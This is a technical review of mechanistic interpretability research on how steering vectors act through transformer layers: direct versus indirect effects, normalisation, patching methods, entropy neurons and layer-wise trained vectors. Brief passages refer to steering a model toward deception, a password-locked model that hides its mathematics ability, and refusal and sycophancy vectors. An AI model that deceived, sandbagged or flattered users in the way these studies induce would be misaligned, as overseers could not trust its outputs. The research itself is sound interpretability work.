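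Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used this expansion in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* to describe image classifiers as collections of $2^n$ paths. The expansion is exact for derivatives. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that it is exact for whole activations only if every sublayer is linear. The output of a nonlinear sublayer on a sum, $f_2(h + f_1(h))$, does not split into a part due to $h$ and a part due to $f_1(h)$. Their method uses Taylor series to split it and tracks a remainder, which may not shrink as terms are added. The logit lens is the crudest case of their method, with the series cut off at its constant term.

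It would be wrong to conclude that a direct effect must be negligible because it is one term in 16.8 million. Suppose, unrealistically, that each $J_k$ just multiplies its input by a number $\varepsilon$. Then a term that passes through $k$ sublayers has size $\varepsilon^k$, and the terms add up to $(1+\varepsilon)^{24}$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
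| 0.01 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.85 | 9.85 |
| −0.1 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.08 |

Every row has the same number of terms, but the indirect effect is small in the first, dominant in the second and almost exactly opposite to the direct effect in the third. Even in the second row, 93 per cent of the indirect effect comes from the 0.08 per cent of terms that pass through one to four sublayers. The 2.7 million terms that pass through exactly twelve sublayers contribute almost nothing.

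Veit and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network, an image classifier with 54 residual blocks. They sampled individual paths and measured the gradient that each one carried back to the input. The gradient fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Nearly all of the total gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. This is evidence that the number of paths is a poor guide to how much they contribute, though the proportions in a language model could be different.

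The size of the terms depends partly on how the network scales its sublayers. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every sublayer's output by a number $\lambda$, so terms through $k$ sublayers carry a factor $\lambda^k$. At $\lambda = 1$, the number of terms grows with depth and can make the output explode, which they say is why deep residual networks have needed normalisation. With $\lambda = 1/n$, the total for each $k$ no longer grows with depth, and they could train networks of thousands of layers without normalisation, although values nearer $1/\sqrt{n}$ gave better accuracy. If $\lambda = 1/n$ and every sublayer's Jacobian were the identity, the total would be $(1 + 1/n)^n$, which never exceeds 2.72, so the direct effect would be more than a third of the total at any depth.

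### Normalisation and softmax

The final normalisation changes the split in two ways. Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, gives its derivative for RMSNorm, the version that skips the subtraction of the mean. Let $r$ be the root mean square of the entries of the final stream $h$, and let $G$ be the diagonal matrix of learned scales, so that the logits are $z = W_U G h / r$. For a small change $\Delta h$, and ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

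$$\Delta z \approx \frac{1}{r}\,W_U G\,\Delta h \;-\; \frac{h\cdot\Delta h}{\|h\|^2}\, z$$

The first term is the sum of the direct and indirect effects from before, divided by $r$. Since $r$ differs between contexts, a vector's direct effect is larger where the stream is shorter. The second term multiplies all the existing logits by the same factor. If the change points partly along the stream, every logit shrinks towards zero and the model becomes less certain.

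A purely direct effect therefore varies somewhat across contexts, even though the underlying list of favoured tokens stays the same. For large pushes, the direct and indirect parts also no longer sum to the total effect, because both change $r$. The cleanest approach is to measure the two parts with $r$ held at its original value and treat the change in $r$ as a third effect.

Because of the softmax, the effect of a logit change on a token's probability depends on the starting probability. Raising one token's logit by 1 takes its probability from 50 to 73 per cent, but from 1 to 2.7 per cent and from 99 to 99.6 per cent. A vector that has the same effect on the logits in every context can therefore look highly selective when probabilities are measured, so tests of token-level action should use logits.

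### Locally linear accounts

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that a model with many nonlinear sublayers can still be usefully described, in a restricted sense, by a different matrix for each prompt. Golden computes the Jacobian of the whole model, from the input embeddings to the final vector, while holding constant the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. Multiplying this "detached" Jacobian by the prompt's embeddings reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden reports this for six families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

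The detached Jacobian has only a few large singular values, and its output directions often decode to words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the leading output directions decode to tokens such as "most" and "one". These directions are at the end of the model, where only the unembedding remains, so they are weak evidence that directions at a middle layer are lists of tokens.

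The detached Jacobian also doesn't predict the effect of a perturbation. Golden notes that it is accurate only at the exact input he computed it for. The activation function Swish, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, shows why. At $x = 1$ the sigmoid factor is 0.731, and holding it fixed gives the right output, 0.731. If a perturbation raises $x$ to 1.1, the frozen version predicts an increase of 0.073, but the real increase is 0.094 because the sigmoid factor also rises. Fixing the attention weights causes a similar error, since a perturbation can change which positions a head attends to. For small perturbations, the ordinary Jacobian is the right tool, even though it doesn't reproduce the output itself.

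### Measuring the two parts

The test that takes the least compute is *direct logit attribution*, which multiplies a vector by the unembedding while holding the normalisation scale fixed. It measures only the direct effect. In the worked example, the result is that B gains 1 wherever the perturbation is applied.

*Activation patching* measures the total effect. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. Steering is the same operation with $h + \alpha v$ as the new activation. Because activation patching needs a separate run for every location, researchers often use *attribution patching* instead, which estimates the effect from gradients. It is faster but misses the same effects as the Jacobian. At the state $(1,1)$, it would also show only that B gains 1.

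*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the three methods by using their scores to steer GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. The prompt stated a false capital and then asked for the capital. Strengthening or weakening each activation in proportion to its score could switch the model between the true and the false answer when the scores came from activation patching or attribution patching, but not when they came from direct logit attribution. The results were the same on a prompt about a different country. This was a small demonstration, and the scores from direct logit attribution were on a much larger scale, which may explain some of the failure. In another model, however, Stoehr and colleagues found that scaling factors trained for steering picked out some attention heads in lower layers, which direct logit attribution tends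 not to do, as one would expect if those heads acted indirectly.

A researcher can separate the direct and indirect effects by recording what every later sublayer adds in the original run, then repeating the run with the push while freezing each sublayer's output at its recorded value. Any change that remains in the model's output is the direct effect, and subtracting it from the total gives the indirect effect. In the example, freezing the layer leaves B's gain of 1 and removes A's gain of 3.

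The result depends on which components are frozen, and published studies freeze different ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how GPT-2 Small predicts who receives something in a sentence, freezes the attention heads but recomputes the MLPs and the normalisation. A head's "direct effect" on the logits therefore includes all routes through later MLPs. If the layer in the worked example were an MLP, this procedure would count all of A's gain as direct. That definition suits a study of how attention heads interact, but it can't show whether a vector acts on tokens without further processing.

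### Patching single paths

*Path patching* goes further and separates the indirect routes from one another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give a general version. They write out the network's computation in full and give each path its own copy of the input. For a state $x$ with two sublayers left, the result is

$$f_2\big(f_1(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_1(x_1) + x_0$$

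If all four copies equal $x$, this is the ordinary model. To test one path, a researcher changes only one copy. Changing $x_0$ gives the direct effect, $x_1$ the effect through the first sublayer only, $x_2$ the effect through the second only, and $x_3$ the effect through both in sequence. These effects correspond to the four terms $I$, $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_2J_1$, but path patching runs the real sublayers, so the change does not have to be small.

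The drawback is that the effects of separate paths no longer have to sum to their combined effect. Suppose $f_2$ is the layer from the worked example, and two paths each raise its input $y$ by 0.4 from a starting value of 1. Neither path alone raises $y$ past 1.5, so each seems to have no effect. Together they raise $y$ to 1.8, and A gains 1.8.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to complete prompts rather than steering vectors. In a two-layer model with no MLPs, they studied *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, so that after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" the model predicts "athan". One hypothesis was that the information an induction head copies, its *value* input, comes straight from the token's embedding, skipping the first layer. This explained 64.1 per cent of the behaviour, on a scale where 0 per cent is no better than assuming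 the heads are irrelevant and 100 per cent matches the original model's loss on every example. Adding the paths through the first layer's heads at the same position raised the figure to 86.2 per cent. For the *query* input, which determines what the head looks for, the corresponding figures were 48.7 and 72.6 per cent, so the first layer carried a good part of the signal in both cases.

The choice of measure can also hide an effect. Averaging signed changes in loss lets improvements on some prompts cancel damage on others. Loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token, so a path that moves probability from "Paris" to "Lyon" counts as unimportant when the correct answer is "Rome". This is a serious drawback for studying output directions, because the aim is to learn the pattern of changes over all tokens. *The Same But Different* (2024) notes that path patching alone only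 identifies which heads matter, so finding out what they compute takes further work.

The 16.8 million paths are too many to test one by one, so researchers usually block them in groups. One way is to make a perturbation skip a sublayer by holding that sublayer's output at its original value while all the others respond. Experiments near the end of a model have done this with attention. Skipping one of 24 sublayers removes half of all paths, but only one of the 24 paths that pass through exactly one sublayer. If short paths carry most of the effect, skipping a sublayer will usually change much less than half of it.

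If removing one sublayer's response changes the output only slightly, that is weak evidence that later layers do not matter. Several sublayers may share the same job, or later ones may compensate for the missing response (self-repair). Veit and colleagues found that deleting almost any single block from a 110-layer image classifier had no noticeable effect on its accuracy, but the error rose steadily as they deleted more blocks.

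### Projecting out token directions

All of these tests change the model's computation. One can also change the vector. The tool-calling study did this with one token at a time, and Gupta extends the idea to any set $T$ of tokens. For a vector meant to make a model deceptive, $T$ might include "lie", "trick", "true" and "honest". Stack the unembedding rows of those tokens, corrected for normalisation, into a matrix $W_T$. The projected vector is

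$$v_\perp = v - W_T^{+}W_T\,v$$

where $W_T^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_T$. Of all the vectors with no direct effect on any token in $T$, this is the closest to $v$. Gupta then compares how far each vector moves a behavioural score $\beta$ from its value without steering:

$$\rho = \frac{\beta(v_\perp) - \beta(0)}{\beta(v) - \beta(0)}$$

$\rho$ should be close to 0 if $v$ works by directly favouring the tokens in $T$, while Gupta expects a value between 0.5 and 1 if $v$ works through later layers. His manuscript sets out the mathematics but reports no measurements.

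Removing a perturbation's direct effect on every token at once is impossible in general. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. A vector $v$ at right angles to all 32,000 rows of $W_U$ must satisfy $W_U v = 0$, and if the rows span all 4,096 dimensions, the only solution is $v = 0$. In the worked example, A and B alone span the plane. Normalisation creates exceptions, but they are of little use. Models that subtract the mean ignore a vector whose entries are all equal, but they usually subtract it before every sublayer too, so such a vector has no effect at all. RMSNorm cancels a perturbation along the current state, but that direction is different in every context.

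The projection test can mislead in two ways. The vector $v_\perp$ may still favour tokens outside $T$, such as synonyms or words in other languages, which could raise a benchmark score. The projection may also remove something that later layers use. In the worked example, the push $(0,1)$ is at right angles to A, so projecting out A leaves it unchanged. A still gains 3 when the push comes before the layer, which correctly shows that the gain is indirect. Projecting out B leaves the zero vector, so the gain in A disappears even though it never came from a direct effect. A high $\rho$ is therefore better evidence of an indirect effect than a low $\rho$ is of a direct one, provided that the score depends only on tokens in $T$.

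The size of $T$ also matters. If $\rho$ falls as more tokens are added to $T$, Gupta treats this as a sign of token-level action. But each added token removes another dimension, and 4,096 independent tokens would leave nothing of any vector. A fair test would compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of unrelated tokens. Gupta does propose repeating the test with several choices of $T$ and reporting how much $\rho$ varies.

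### Neurons that change only the confidence

No vector is at right angles to the whole vocabulary, but some come close. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the unembedding of GPT-2 Small nearly erases about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so a vector in this subspace barely changes any logit directly. Even so, a few neurons in the last layer have large output weights that point almost entirely into it.

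These *entropy neurons* act through the final normalisation. Their output makes the stream longer, so the normalisation divides everything else in it by a larger number, and all the logits shrink by the same factor, which leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. Suppose a neuron adds a vector as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. The stream's length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a gap of 4 between the top two logits shrinks to 2.8, and the odds of the top token over the second drop from about 55 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

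To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were not significantly different. For the six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, in some cases nearly all of it. The last layer of LLaMA-2 7B also contains neurons that write mainly into the nearly erased dimensions and act through the normalisation.

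One of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons becomes active when the model detects repeated text and predicts the next token with high confidence. Holding the neuron's activation at its level before the repetition reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions by up to 70 per cent. The neuron therefore seems to lower the model's confidence, which limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. Disabling three induction heads in the middle layers brought the neuron's activation close to its normal level. A perturbation in those layers could therefore affect the output indirectly, by changing the model's confidence rather than the token it predicts.

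The last layer also has neurons that adjust the model's confidence by acting on the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues call them *token frequency neurons* because they raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. Their effect is purely token-level, since they act on the same list of tokens each time, even though no single word stands out.

An entropy neuron's output direction is neither a token direction nor an abstract one. It favours no particular token, and it can't be abstract in the sense used here because no later layers process it. Direct logit attribution detects almost none of its effect. Comparing logits across contexts could make it look abstract, because shrinking every logit by a tenth changes each token's logit by an amount that depends on the context. Freezing the later layers and the normalisation scale separately avoids this mistake, because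 the effect survives when the layers are frozen but largely disappears when the scale is frozen.

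## What does a perturbation do in the last layers?

Entropy neurons are unusual, since many other neurons in the late layers favour particular tokens. A perturbation made in those layers also has few layers left to turn it into anything else. Researchers have tested how far this holds for steering vectors by adding them at different depths.

### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) applied the unembedding to the output weights of individual MLP neurons. In the upper layers, the tokens a neuron favoured were often plausible next words for the kind of text that activated it, but in the lower layers they rarely were.

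Ignoring normalisation, a neuron with activation $n$ and output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ directly changes the logit of token $t$ by $n\,(u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}})$. Only $n$ varies with context, so the neuron's direct effect always falls on the same list of tokens. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that these lists often have a theme. By increasing the activations of a few neurons with suitable themes, they cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

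*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined how these dot products are distributed across the vocabulary. It identified *prediction neurons*, which strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and *suppression neurons*, which strongly lower the logits of a small set. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. The paper also described the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues later explained.

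In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark place these neurons within a proposed four-stage account of inference. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, and the next layers build features of the text. From about halfway through, the model turns those features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed. The later J-lens study of Claude models also found that the final layers are aligned with the output.

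The neuron studies measure only direct effects. In the last layer, these account for nearly all of a neuron's effect, but in earlier layers a neuron's token list leaves out whatever later layers do in response. The studies also describe what the model itself writes into the residual stream, but a vector that a researcher adds could behave differently.

### One trained vector per layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a steering vector for one layer at a time to make a model better at mathematics. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama3.1-8B-It, which has 32. Both papers by this group number the layers from zero.

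The training method is reinforcement learning. The vector starts at zero and the model's own weights stay frozen. At each step the model writes 16 solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program checks the final answers. If $r$ is the reward for a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, and $b$ is the average reward for all solutions to that problem, the vector moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

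where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the steered model writes $y$. Solutions that do better than average become more likely. The reward depends only on the answer, so the training could equally well produce a vector that favours certain tokens or one that acts on abstract features.

These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, when the model samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities:

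| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B-It |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Best single vector | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The last-layer vector closes just over half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model in Qwen, but only about a fifth of it in Llama.

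The last-layer scores also give an upper limit on the direct effect of a vector at an earlier layer. No layer follows the last-layer vector, so it shifts the final residual stream by the same amount in every context, and training it searches for the best such shift. The direct effect of a layer-16 vector is also a constant shift of the final stream, so this effect should account for no more than the 15.1 points that the last-layer vector gains. But the layer-16 vector gains 25.8 points. Unless the training missed a much better last-layer vector, the other 10.7 points must come from how later layers respond. In Llama, the best single vector gains 13.0 points and the last-layer vector only 3.0, so the share from later layers is even larger.

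The size of this difference depends on how the model picks its tokens. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, Qwen scores 24.8 with no vector, 38.7 with the last-layer vector and 43.9 with the best single vector. A constant shift therefore achieves nearly three-quarters of the best gain. Llama's greedy score is almost the same with the last-layer vector (21.6) as without it (21.5), so the vector's small gain in Llama under sampling may come largely from making the choice of tokens less random.

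The response of later layers can also do harm. In Qwen, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21, well below the last-layer vector. If later layers had not responded to them, the residual stream would have carried them to the same place as the last-layer vector, and they could have matched its score. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25. A vector they trained just after that step did about as well as the one at layer 25.

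### The opening word

To find out what the last-layer vector in Qwen does, Sinii and colleagues compared it with every token's unembedding vector. The closest match was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, and several of the other top matches were variant spellings of it. About 14 per cent of the last-layer vector's squared length therefore lies along the direction for "To".

They then measured how the vector changed the model's token probabilities on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were for "To", mostly at the first token of the answer, even though the vector is present at every position. This happens because, after the softmax, the same boost to the logit for "To" raises its probability far more where "To" is already a plausible next token, as at the start of a solution, than in the middle of an equation.

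In the decisive test, Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt, without adding a vector, and let the untrained model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75 per cent of the gain from the last-layer vector.

This perturbation clearly acts at the token level, but it still changes how well the model does mathematics. Once the answer begins with "To", perhaps as the start of "To solve this problem", the model's ordinary computation produces the rest of the solution. A large improvement on a hard task is therefore weak evidence that a vector acts on anything abstract. This result also makes it more plausible that the DCT vector that partly unlocked the password-protected mathematics model worked by changing the opening word, although that vector was added at a much earlier layer.

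The Llama result is similar but less clear. The last-layer vector's closest tokens were "final" and "Step", with cosines of only 0.12 and 0.11. The main change in probability was again at the first token, where "Step" became more likely. Appending "Step" to the prompt improved the untrained model under both decoding methods, and under greedy decoding it did better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector does worse because it stays active after the first token and so disrupts the generation of later tokens. Training on a different set of problems produced the same words, "To" for Qwen and "Step" for Llama.

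### One layer earlier

A vector at the second-to-last layer has one attention sublayer and one MLP ahead of it. Sinii and colleagues took the trained vector and added it at three different points in the last layer:

- before the attention, so that the whole layer can respond
- between the attention and the MLP, so that only the MLP can respond
- after the MLP, so that only the direct effect remains.

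In Qwen, adding the vector after the MLP worked about as well as the last-layer vector. Adding it between the attention and the MLP kept over half of the full gain, which the study takes as a sign that the MLP is the main contributor. This inference seems too strong, because that run also includes the direct effect. The last-layer vector gains 15.1 points and the second-to-last one gains 22.6, so if the direct effect alone adds about as much as the last-layer vector, it accounts for about two-thirds of the full gain.

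The attention turned out to play a simple part. Each attention head uses queries and keys to decide which positions to read, and values to decide what to copy from them. Adding the vector to the query or key input of any single head made little difference. Adding it to the value input of one particular head made up the missing gain. If a head gives weight $a_j$ to position $j$ and multiplies the vector there by a matrix $W_V$, adding $s$ at every position gives

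$$\sum_j a_j\,(h_j + s)\,W_V = \sum_j a_j\,h_j\,W_V + s\,W_V$$

because the weights sum to one. Leaving normalisation aside, the head adds the same extra vector whatever it attends to. This is an indirect effect that does not depend on the context, at least until it reaches the MLP. A vector that the team trained directly between the attention and the MLP scored 38.8, slightly more than the original.

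In Llama, the direct effect was again close to that of the last-layer vector, which gains 3.0 points, compared with 8.4 for the second-to-last one. Skipping the attention kept about 70 per cent of the gain, so the direct effect, the MLP and the attention each supply roughly a third. No single head accounted for the attention's share, so several heads probably act together. A vector trained after the attention reached 19.9, almost the same as the original 20.1, so the attention isn't needed to reach that score, though the original vector may still use it.

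The second-to-last vector in Qwen also promotes "To" at the start of an answer. Elsewhere it favours words for a process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and structural tokens such as newlines and Python comment markers. Its effect looks more dependent on context than that of the last-layer vector. However, the study measures probabilities rather than logits, so a vector that promotes the same list of tokens in every context could look just as selective, as happened with "To".

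### Changes that drift apart and come together

Most of the best vectors are in the middle of the network. Sinii and colleagues asked whether these vectors work by turning into the vectors trained at later layers. For a vector $s_i$ added at layer $i$, they recorded the change at each later layer $\ell$, which gives the output direction there. They then averaged two cosine similarities over many tokens. *Consistency* compares the change at each token with the average change, and shows how much the output direction depends on the context. *Alignment* compares the change with $s_\ell$, the vector they had trained at layer $\ell$. If later layers did not respond, the change would equal $s_i$ everywhere and the consistency would be 1.

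For the vector at layer 10 in Qwen, the results were:

| Target layer | Consistency | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 19 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 27 (last) | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The output direction varies increasingly with the context over the following layers, then becomes more consistent across contexts at the end. The pattern is much the same for the other source layers in Qwen. In Llama, consistency is lowest in the middle layers. For a vector at layer 0, it falls to 0.24 at layer 11 and rises back to 0.57 at the last layer.

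The low alignment means an early vector does not simply become the later layers' own vectors. It could still have the same effect as them, since Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found hundreds of orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. Sinii and colleagues tested this possibility at layers 14 and 15 by training two more vectors, orthogonal to the original and to each other. Each new vector gave lower accuracy than the one before, and Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms.

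By the end of the network, however, the changes resemble one another. For each source layer, the study averaged the change at the last layer and compared the averages in pairs. Excluding the last source layer, every pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, and the layers formed two groups, 0 to 17 and 18 to 26. The last layer's average had a similarity of about 0.21 to the rest. Llama shows a similar divide.

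These results partly support both views of output directions. Vectors that have little in common where they enter the model produce similar average shifts just before the unembedding, as one would expect if they all ended up favouring similar tokens. But training produces a different shift when it can only act on tokens directly. Also, at a consistency of 0.70, roughly half of the squared length of a typical change lies outside the average direction and varies from token to token. No constant shift found by training did as well as the middle-layer vectors, which suggests that this varying part matters.

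The consistency may also be somewhat inflated because all the texts are mathematics problems, and even a vector that acts on abstract features could produce similar shifts in similar texts. The study doesn't report which tokens the shared shift favours, so that shift could partly reflect a change in confidence.

### Reading the vectors layer by layer

Some of the same researchers had already tried to read trained vectors as tokens. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors at all layers of a model at once. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 66 to 87 per cent, matching the result of training all the weights. The researchers then listed the 50 tokens closest to each vector and asked OpenAI's o3 model to translate them and sort them into topics.

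| Layer | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | programming; names of people and places | "tostring", ".SQL", "Antonio", "Switzerland" |
| 17 | accuracy and logical necessity | "correctness", "precision", "derive", "answer" |
| 30 | connecting words | "because", "therefore", "however", "step" |

The words at layer 30 were in several languages, including Chinese, French and German. Only one layer follows, so the list probably gives a fair idea of the vector's direct effect. The list also fits the later finding that late vectors favour words that organise a solution.

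The readings at layers 2 and 17 are much harder to trust. The paper suggests that the model uses the structure of programming languages at layer 2 and checks its reasoning at layer 17. These are logit-lens readings, and the paper warns that later layers may change the signal. It is also easy to find themes in a list of 50 tokens after asking a language model to look for them, so a list for a random vector would have been a useful comparison. Because the vectors were trained together, a vector at one layer may also partly compensate for another.

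### Following a letter or a meaning

If vectors added in late layers act on tokens, a multiple-choice test can be misleading about their effect. A vector that seems to make a model judge an action "acceptable" may only make it answer "C". Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two effects in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stand for.

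Gao and colleagues' main test uses NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a particular context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for an engineer but expected of a chef. The prompt describes the case and lists the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They subtract the mean activation for taboo cases from the mean for expected cases, both taken just before the answer, to get a vector that pushes from taboo to expected. The vector could represent the meaning "expected" or the letter "C".

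Now let A stand for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that acts on the meaning should raise A relative to B, while one that acts on the letters should still raise C relative to A. The study measured both shifts in log-probability for every assignment of the letters, averaged them over four models and three pairs of labels, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. It added each vector about three-quarters of the way through the model.

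| A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vector's shift towards the original letter never drops below 3, whereas its shift towards the meaning depends heavily on the assignment and is negative twice. If the vector's effect depended only on the meaning, the shift towards the meaning would stay near 4.63 in every row.

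The vector's effect could also depend on the option's position in the list, so the study varied the order of the options. It also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. Position mattered less than the letter in all four models. Across all these conditions, the letter mattered more than the meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but the meaning mattered more in Qwen (2.20 against 1.55).

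Changing the symbols weakened the effect everywhere. In Mistral, the shift towards the original option was 4.68 with A, B and C, 0.97 with X, Y and Z, and 0.32 with numbers. A vector for the abstract idea of "the third option" should have carried over better. The vectors seem to act mainly on particular letters, although some of the effect carries over to the other symbols. Gao and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the model represents an abstract position in a list.

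### The depth at which letters take over

Gao and colleagues repeated the test at four depths, with the vectors rescaled to the same length. The figures here are differences in probability:

| Depth | Shift towards the letter | Letter shift minus meaning shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the network, the vectors follow the meaning more than the letter. In Llama and Mistral, they have switched to following the letter more by 62.5 per cent of the way through. Qwen and Gemma switch later, but in all four models the vectors follow the letter more at 75 and 87.5 per cent. This fits the account of stages, in which models start turning features into candidate tokens at about the midpoint. It is also relevant to the exchange between Mack and his reader, because DCT's usual target, layer 20 of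 32, is about 62.5 per cent of the way through, close to where the switch happens.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of remaining layers. The team added each vector at the same depth where they computed it, so late vectors may follow letters because of what they contain, because few layers remain, or both. Computing a vector at the midpoint and adding it at 75 per cent depth, and the reverse, would help separate these explanations.

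A perturbation can follow a letter without acting on it directly. To find the directions that matter for the letters, Gao and colleagues computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits with respect to the residual stream at 75 per cent depth. These gradients pass through the remaining layers, so they include indirect effects. The gradients from many prompts nearly fit into a space of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model. The part of the steering vector in that space had only 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length, but on its own it kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. The rest of the vector kept 1.0 per cent.

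They also tried vectors built without any NormBank labels for the behaviour itself. The difference between two letters' unembedding vectors shifted the letter probabilities by 0.152, and the average gradient, at the same length, shifted them by 0.417. The original steering vector shifted them by 0.215. The gradient vector had nearly three times the effect of the unembedding difference, so the remaining layers must be amplifying it. The effect is close to token-level, since it favours much the same letters whatever they mean, but a good part of it reaches the output indirectly.

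The Jacobian predicted changes in the logits well here. On separate prompts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real changes at a quarter of the usual steering strength and 0.83 at full strength.

### Where meaning wins

The position in the text from which a vector is taken matters as much as the layer. When Gao and colleagues took their activations at the end of the description, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. The shift towards the meaning was also below 0.01, so this did not produce a cleaner vector for the meaning. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) likewise finds, in three models and four families of tasks, that changing only the source of the activations can change how well steering works. It argues that good vectors capture what the model is about to do, whether or not the desired behaviour appears in the source text. That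 could be a plan or the next letter, so the argument does not settle whether perturbations act on tokens or on abstract features.

Whether models follow the letter or the meaning also depends on the dataset. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, the models on average followed the letter more than the meaning under all five new assignments. Qwen again differed, following the meaning under all five. It was often the most accurate of the four models on this task, which might partly explain the difference, but Gemma was also fairly accurate and followed the letter strongly.

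On Social Chemistry 101, where a model judges actions as bad, ok or good, the effect followed the answer's meaning rather than its token under all five assignments. Depth could explain much of the difference from NormBank, because the vectors were also added at different layers. Llama and Mistral used layer 16 of 32 and Gemma used layer 20 of 42, so three of the four models were perturbed at about the midpoint, where the effect had followed the meaning on NormBank too.

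A vector that acts on the answer letters in a multiple-choice test should have little effect on free-form answers. Gao and colleagues tested this with published vectors for three behaviours in two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to pick the refusing option, but it did not make them refuse more in free-form answers. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but raised the ratings of free-form answers by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale.

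## What happens to a perturbation with many layers still ahead?

A steering vector added in the last few layers affects the output mostly directly. The effect of one added near the start depends on whether the dozens of sublayers after it amplify it, leave it unchanged or cancel it. Distance from the output therefore affects both how a perturbation acts and how strongly.

### How much do later layers respond?

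Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. They ran most of their tests in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. If a later layer adds $c$ in the ordinary run and $\bar c$ after the skip, their score is $\|c - \bar c\| / \|c\|$. They took the maximum over positions and prompts so that a dependence that matters only occasionally would still show up.

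Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later layers' contributions much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's predictions about as much. We would expect this if late layers affect the output mainly directly rather than through later layers. The logit lens also begins to match the model's final prediction around the network's midpoint.

In another test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain token position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers at the very top. So a vector added only to the prompt, in the second half of the network, should affect the answer mainly through the answer's first token.

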